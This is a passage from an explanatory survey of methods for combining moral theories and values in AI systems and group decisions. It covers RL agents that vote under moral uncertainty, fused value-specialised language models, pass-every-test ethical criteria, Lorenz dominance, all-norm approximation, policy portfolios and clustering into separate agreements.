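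A designer convinced of theory C would apply a moral solution by choosing Z, whatever the other eight people thought. Compromise and epistemic solutions could also lead to different choices. Suppose all five supporters of A learnt it from the same teacher and never examined it. A compromise would still count them as five people, but somebody looking for the moral truth might treat them as little more than one opinion and lower the credence in A to 0.2. If the credences in B and C stayed in the same proportion to each other, Z would win with an expected score of 8.0 to Y's 7.9.

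A group owes its members fairness, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can be unfair to a theory. A person who drops a theory after hearing a good argument against it wrongs no one, whereas a group that ignored five of its members would need a justification. Members can also misreport their values to get a better result, a problem that doesn't arise for a person who knows what each theory implies. MacAskill and colleagues therefore don't count resistance to strategic voting as an advantage of a voting rule.

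Robinson argues that the choice between the three kinds of solution is best understood as a matter of moral risk. Credences don't settle the choice. Someone who is also unsure which decision rule to use faces the same regress as a group choosing how to vote.

### Moral uncertainty in a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built rules of this kind into software agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They replaced the single reward with separate scores for each moral theory. They tested the agents on small grids representing the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes.

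In one version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two bystanders, or do nothing and let it hit X people. The researchers assigned these scores:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The deontological scores include only harm the agent causes, and pushing scores worse than diverting. When X is large, diverting the trolley is a compromise like option Y.

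Ecoffet and Lehman's first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learning program and an equal budget of votes. The programs cast votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. The rule almost never produced the compromise, because each program learnt to put all its votes on its preferred action, and the more credible theory then determined the outcome. In a simpler version with two options, the more credible theory also won no matter how many people were on the track. The number of people mattered only when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the programs could gain by saving votes for the second.

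Under Ecoffet and Lehman's second rule, variance voting, agents diverted the trolley when the two credences were close, and did so more readily as X grew. The rule responded to X because they averaged the variance over all the situations an agent met, instead of normalising each one separately. But adding an action that no agent chose could still change what the agents did. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, in many cases the agents switched from saving the larger number to doing nothing. Adding it did not affect Nash voting in their test.

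Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one rule over the other, and suggest that the best choice may depend on the setting. Their experiments are useful mainly for showing how the rules behave, since the researchers wrote the moral scores by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a designer could set the credences by surveying stakeholders. This would turn the number of people who support a theory into a degree of belief in it, which is reasonable only if a theory's popularity is evidence that it is true.

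### Language models with different moral outlooks

More recent systems combine moral outlooks in language models. In *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each to favour a different value: authority, care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. These are closer to personal values than to whole moral theories.

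All five models answer the same question. Another language model breaks their answers into single moral claims, such as "Ensuring your child grows up healthy is important", and a classifier scores every claim on each of the five values. The system then combines the scores, or the rankings based on them, for each of the 26 possible groups of two or more values. Despite the word "fusion", it keeps only one claim from one of the five models and rewrites it as the final answer.

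Wu and colleagues compared the results with answers that people had revised. The table shows two measures of similarity, one based on shared wording and the other on meaning. For the earlier method, which Pierre Dognin and colleagues published in 2025, the table shows the better of the two versions tested.

| System | Wording (ROUGE-L) | Meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (loyalty) | 0.138 | 0.866 |
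| Earlier method | 0.145 | 0.875 |
| Average of scores | 0.159 | 0.883 |
| Weighted scores | 0.160 | 0.883 |
| Average of rankings | 0.169 | 0.885 |
| Weighted rankings | 0.169 | 0.885 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that fusion improves alignment with human values, but their test favours their own system. From the claims produced by the 26 combinations, they picked the one closest to the human-revised answer, which would not be available in ordinary use, and then scored the result against that same answer. Choosing from several candidates in this way would raise the score even if combining values did nothing useful.

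The weights also have no moral basis, because they depend on how much a model's pattern of scores differs from the others', not on how confident anyone is in a value or how many people hold it. Under the published formulas, the model that differs most gets the most weight when the system combines scores and the least when it combines rankings. Neither version did noticeably better than a plain average, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight each outlook should have.

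## Looking for options that do well under every principle

Weights between moral principles are hard to justify, so some methods try to avoid them. A group can accept only options that pass a test for every principle, or rule out any option that is worse than some other option under every principle. It can also look for an option that is close to the best under each principle, draw up a short list, or split into smaller groups that each reach their own agreement.

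### Passing every test

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply three tests to the if–then rules of an AI system. They call each rule an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. A plan is ethical only if it passes all three:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still hold if everybody who had them acted in the same way.
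- Autonomy: the plan doesn't conflict with another person's ethical plans, as far as the agent can rationally believe, unless that person has given informed consent.
- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that no other available plan that passes the tests of generalisation and autonomy would produce more total utility.

Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the generalisation test. If everybody with those reasons stole, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it.

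The utility test compares only plans that have passed the other two tests, so no gain in utility can make up for a violation of autonomy. People's opinions and habits count only as facts, so a survey of shop owners could show how they would respond to widespread theft, but it couldn't justify theft.

In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Failing to brake conflicts with the pedestrian's plans, because they all require staying alive and uninjured. Braking passes the autonomy test, because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end collision might not happen, even if one is likely. The driver should therefore brake. By the same reasoning, braking would pass even if it had a 95% chance of killing the second driver. A pass-or-fail test avoids weights, but it requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide the case.

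The wording of a plan matters too. Suppose a man steps into the road to catch a bus, and a stranger pulls him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed. The stranger respects his autonomy, because his plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. If his plan had been to cross regardless, the same act could have violated his autonomy.

### When nothing passes

Suppose instead that braking were certain to kill the second driver. Both plans, braking and not braking, would then fail the autonomy test. The utility test couldn't choose between them, because it compares a plan only with plans that pass the other tests, and neither would. Kim and colleagues give no rule for such cases. An earlier version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), adds that the three conditions "may not be jointly sufficient", so a plan that passes them all might still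 be wrong.

In a moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Antigone, who ought to bury her brother and also ought to obey the ruler of the city. *Moral dilemmas and the limits of ethical theory* argues that no ethical theory can avoid dilemmas and that an adequate one should admit them. A group that has to act still needs a way to choose when no plan passes every test. It could drop the least important test or choose the plan that harms the fewest people, but either rule ranks some moral claims above others, which the tests were meant to avoid.

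A group that merges its values can run into the same problem if it sets a ceiling for each principle. The six members graded tradition against security at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose the utilitarians accept any consensus with a total gap of at most 1.3, and the egalitarians accept any with a largest gap of at most 0.5. Every consensus from 0.4 to 0.425 satisfies both. If the egalitarians lower their ceiling to 0.45, no consensus satisfies both, because it would have to be at least 0.45, which makes the total gap at least 1.4.

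The designer chooses the tests and the thresholds. Kim and colleagues use total utility for simplicity, but they note that one could instead maximise the lowest utility, as Rawls would, or combine the two aims. The designer therefore still has to choose between utilitarianism and egalitarianism when defining the utility test.

### Comparing running totals

Sometimes one option is at least as good as another under a range of principles. Suppose three people would have welfare levels of 2, 4 and 6 under one option. The table compares this option with two others by adding up welfare from the worst-off person upwards.

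| Welfare levels | Worst-off person | Worst-off two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

The running totals for (2, 4, 6) are never below those for (1, 4, 7), and two of them are higher. Economists call this generalised Lorenz dominance. Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 what such comparisons imply when two distributions have the same total, and Anthony Shorrocks extended the result in 1983 to distributions with different totals.

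The dominant option is at least as good under every measure of social welfare that is increasing, impartial and averse to inequality. A measure is increasing if more welfare for one person makes the result better, and impartial if it doesn't matter who has which level. It is averse to inequality if moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the gap between them doesn't grow. Taking one unit from the person at 7 and giving it to the person at 1 turns (1, 4, 7) into (2, 4, 6), so all such measures favour the change. A utilitarian, who cares only about the total, is indifferent.

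The running totals of (2, 4, 6) and (1, 4, 8) cross, so neither option dominates the other. The first is better for the worst-off person, but its total is 12 instead of 13, so it ranks higher under Rawls's principle and lower under Bentham's.

For the six members, welfare can again be the negative of the gap, so lower running totals are better.

| Consensus | Largest gap | Largest two | Largest three | Largest four | Largest five | All six |
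|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A consensus of 0.5 dominates every higher value, including 0.6, which was the best answer by González-Pachón and Romero's approximation of Marx's principle, and 0.3 dominates every value below it. Between 0.3 and 0.5, a higher consensus always lowers the largest gap but raises the total, so no value in that range dominates another. Removing dominated options rules out the answers that neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian would want, but leaves the whole range over which they disagree.

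In special cases, one option is best under all the measures at once. In *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra*, Schoot Uiterkamp (2025) investigates when this happens, with power management problems in mind. The six members have no such option.

Whoever runs the comparison must still decide how to measure welfare, and the result is only as reliable as that measure. Impartiality also rules out extra weight for influential members and special treatment for people with a prior right. If the running totals cross, the group must still choose a principle.

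### One option close to the best under every principle

Computer scientists have looked for a single option that is nearly the best under many measures, and much of this work is about sharing jobs between machines. Here the p-distance measures the machines' workloads instead of members' gaps, so p = 1 minimises the total load and p = ∞ minimises the heaviest load. Azar, Epstein and colleagues, in *All-norm approximation algorithms*, define an all-norm ρ-approximation as one solution whose result is at most ρ times the lowest possible for every p. For identical machines, Azar and Taub (2004), in *All-Norm Approximation for Scheduling on Identical Machines*, lowered the guaranteed ρ to 1.388, from the 1.5 established in 1975. This means one schedule is at most 38.8% worse than the best, whichever p is right.

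Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, cover broader families of measures. They consider every symmetric concave function of benefits, such as shares of a computer network's capacity, and every symmetric convex function of costs. Symmetric functions treat people alike, and concave ones have diminishing returns.

This approach is closely related to Lorenz dominance. Suppose a solution's costs are added up from largest to smallest. If every running total is within a factor α of the lowest possible, the solution is also within a factor α of the best under every symmetric monotonic norm. These norms treat people alike and never fall when somebody's cost rises, and they include every p-distance with equal weights. For the six members, checking six running totals is therefore enough. The table shows this check for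 a consensus of 0.41.

| Number of largest gaps added | Lowest possible total | Total at 0.41 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

A consensus of 0.41 is therefore at most 24% worse than the best for every p, including values nobody has considered. No single consensus can improve much on that bound. At p = 2 and p = 3, a consensus of 0.41 is within 1.5% of the best.

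This result uses no explicit weights, but like the re-weighted sum, it treats a 24% shortfall from the utilitarian ideal and a 24% shortfall from the egalitarian ideal as equally serious.

How close one option can come depends on the problem. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, give guarantees for several:

- When the costs are the times at which jobs finish, some schedule is always within a factor of 4 of the best under every symmetric monotonic norm. A fast algorithm can find one within a factor of 8.
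- When a vehicle visits a list of places and the costs are the waiting times, some route is always within a factor of 5.83. In some cases no route is within 1.78.
- When workers of different speeds share identical jobs and the costs are their workloads, the factor can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of workers.

A factor of 4 allows the longest wait to be four times as long as necessary, and few people would say that this does well under an egalitarian principle. These factors are worst cases, and a particular group may do much better, as the six members do. Guarantees for some other problems weaken as the problem grows. *Pricing for Fairness* (Cho and Goel, 2005) describes an allocation of network capacity that is within a logarithmic factor of the best under every symmetric, non-decreasing, concave utility function that assigns zero to zero.

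The analyst chooses the family of measures and decides how large a shortfall is acceptable. The members don't have to name a principle, and the calculation doesn't depend on which one they hold.

### Short lists with a good option for each principle

If no single option comes close enough to the best under every principle, a set of options might include one that does for each principle. Gupta and colleagues study such sets, called portfolios, which are chosen so that, for every measure in a family, at least one solution is within a factor α of the best.

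For the six members, a portfolio of two consensuses, 0.3 and 0.5, contains an option within about 7% of the best for every p. The consensus of 0.3 covers values of p up to about 2.4, and 0.5 covers the rest. The single consensus of 0.41 is only guaranteed to be within 24%. But the group still has to choose between the two options in the portfolio, because they can lead to different decisions. In the decision about the old market hall, 0.3 closes the hall and 0.5 keeps it open.

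Portfolios help most where a single solution does badly. For the workers who share identical jobs, Gupta and colleagues can build a portfolio that has, for each ordered norm, a solution within a factor just above 4 of the best possible. Ordered norms are measures that give the most weight to the people with the largest burdens. The portfolio's size grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. A hundredfold increase in workers multiplies the square root of their number by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm.

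A list of options can also come as close to the best as desired when the problem has only a few requirements, such as a few types of job to complete, but the list is then longer. For a fixed degree of closeness, an upper limit on its length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of workers when there is one requirement, the 8th power of that logarithm when there are two, and the 21st power when there are three.

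The choice of measures matters for portfolios. A single solution that does well on every running total also does well for every p, but a portfolio that covers every running total may not, because it can use different solutions for different totals, whereas a p-distance can depend on several totals at once. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) gives an extreme example. Two solutions together achieve the best result for every running total, but no portfolio of fixed size can stay within a constant factor of the best result for every p as the number of objectives grows. The required size grows very slowly, roughly with the cube root of a logarithm.

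### Portfolios for learning systems

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, extend portfolios to reinforcement learning, where each solution is a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. Each stakeholder has a separate reward, and the system scores a policy by an average of those rewards:

( (1/N) · Σ xᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

In this formula, N is the number of stakeholders and xᵢ is the reward of stakeholder i. Because the formula averages benefits instead of gaps, its p runs in the opposite direction from the distance measure's. A p of 1 gives utilitarian welfare, and a p of minus infinity gives egalitarian welfare, where only the lowest reward counts. At p = 0, the formula becomes the Nth root of the Nash product, so it selects the same policy as the product.

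The algorithm starts with a p so low that the best policy for it is also good enough for every lower p. With 12 stakeholders and a target of 90% of the best possible welfare, this p is about −23.6. The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which the same policy still meets the target, adds the best policy for that p, and repeats the search from there until it reaches p = 1. Because the average never falls as p rises, a policy meets the target throughout an interval if its score at the lower end is at least 90% of the best possible score at the upper end. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to check every p in between.

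Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that the number of policies depends on the target and on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, but not on the number of stakeholders.

They tested the algorithm on three problems. In a simulated disaster, a relief agency shared supplies between 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. In a health programme run by the Indian organisation ARMMAN, staff chose which mothers to phone in order to keep them engaged with its recorded health messages. In a simulated taxi service, a driver served four routes. The table shows the smallest share of the best possible welfare that each portfolio achieved over the range of p.

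| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster relief | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | – |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

For the health calls, one policy is within 8% of the best under every principle in the family, so the choice of principle makes little difference to total welfare as the formula measures it. In the disaster, the first policy guarantees only 71% of the best, but a quicker method that Kim, Moondra and colleagues also tested found a single policy that guarantees 88.5%. That method's results levelled off at 92.1% with two or more policies.

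For the taxi service, a portfolio of eight policies did worse than one of three. Kim, Moondra and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies. In all three tests, the algorithm chose from a finite set of policies trained beforehand, so the shares are measured against the best policy in that set. The shares would be lower if measured against a better policy outside it.

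Policies that achieve a high share of total welfare can also differ in who benefits. For the health programme, the researchers show a portfolio of three policies whose effects differ by age group and education level. The programme's staff can compare these effects before choosing a policy, which is easier than choosing a value of p. The affected mothers have a say only if the staff ask them.

### Separate agreements for separate groups

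Portfolios offer one group several possible decisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead divide the group and give each part its own value system. Each member sets two limits on concessions, one for judgements of actions and one for the weights of values.

The calculation first links members whose value systems are close enough to satisfy both members' limits. In each round, members move a little towards the people they are linked to, but are also pulled back towards their original position. Links form and break as the distances change. Each group of members who remain connected eventually arrives at its own shared value system.

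The force that pulls members back depends on how much they care about a value. For one judgement, a member's utility is:

−( (x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ) )²

Here xᵢ is the member's own judgement, x is the proposed group judgement, and ωᵢ is the weight the member gives to the value concerned. In one example, four friends judge how safe a private car is on a scale from 1 to 7. Their judgements are 7, 3, 3 and 1, and their weights for safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four form one group, the agreed judgement is about 3.05, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The friend with a weight of 0.6 has four times as much influence as the one with a weight of 0.2.

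This formula contains an ethical principle. It adds up squared gaps, as the p-distance does at p = 2, but gives members more weight on the values they care about. Every group uses the same formula, so the method produces several agreements under one principle. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe it as a mixture of utilitarian and egalitarian ideas and suggest allowing other principles in future work.

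The limits may also protect members less than they seem to. A member's limit is supposed to cap the distance between the agreement and that member's original value system, but the published procedure checks only the current distance between pairs of members. Suppose five members with equal weights judge an action at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and none will concede more than 0.25. Neighbours are only 0.2 apart, which is within the limit, so if the steps are small, all five end up at 0.5. The members who started at 0.1 and 0.9 have then conceded 0.4, which is more than their limit allows.

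### How separate agreements compare with one consensus

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch energy consultation, with 876 participants, and on the European Values Study, with 36 countries. They gave every member the same limits on how far they would concede, rather than asking members for their own. They based the limits on the distances between pairs of members, and the strictest limit was the 25th percentile of those distances.

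| Limit on concessions | Groups in the energy consultation | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs fall within it | 45 | 11 |
| Half of pairs | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters of pairs | 3 | 1 |
| All pairs | 1 | Not tested |

They compared these agreements with the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues' method produces under each of the utilitarian and egalitarian settings. In the energy consultation, the utilitarian consensus left some participants with very low utility. The egalitarian consensus for judgements kept everyone's utility between −12.33 and −8, but most participants did worse than under the separate agreements. In the European data, having even two agreements greatly reduced the spread of utilities.

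Part of this improvement is automatic, because a member who keeps their own value system has a utility of 0, the highest possible. A method that left all 876 participants in groups of one would therefore have a perfect score without any agreement. With the strictest limit, many of the 45 groups did have only one member. The comparison also favours the new method because it uses the utility formula which that method maximises, whereas the older method minimises a different distance. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same groups and score them on a measure that neither was designed to optimise.

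The European countries split into two groups. One is mostly eastern, but includes Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity, while the other is mostly western and leans towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the religious group judges both divorce and adoption by homosexual couples more favourably than the permissive group does. This is surprising given the earlier figures for Azerbaijan and Iceland, so the labels of the two groups may be swapped.

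For the energy consultation, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. One group ranks becoming the country's energy supplier as the best of the six options and another ranks it worst, a conflict that a single consensus would hide. The researchers suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if members of the same group tend to live near one another.

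That would work for local energy generation, but the municipality can't both become the national supplier and decline to. For that kind of decision, officials would have to choose one of the eight agreements or merge them, and they would need an ethical principle to do either.
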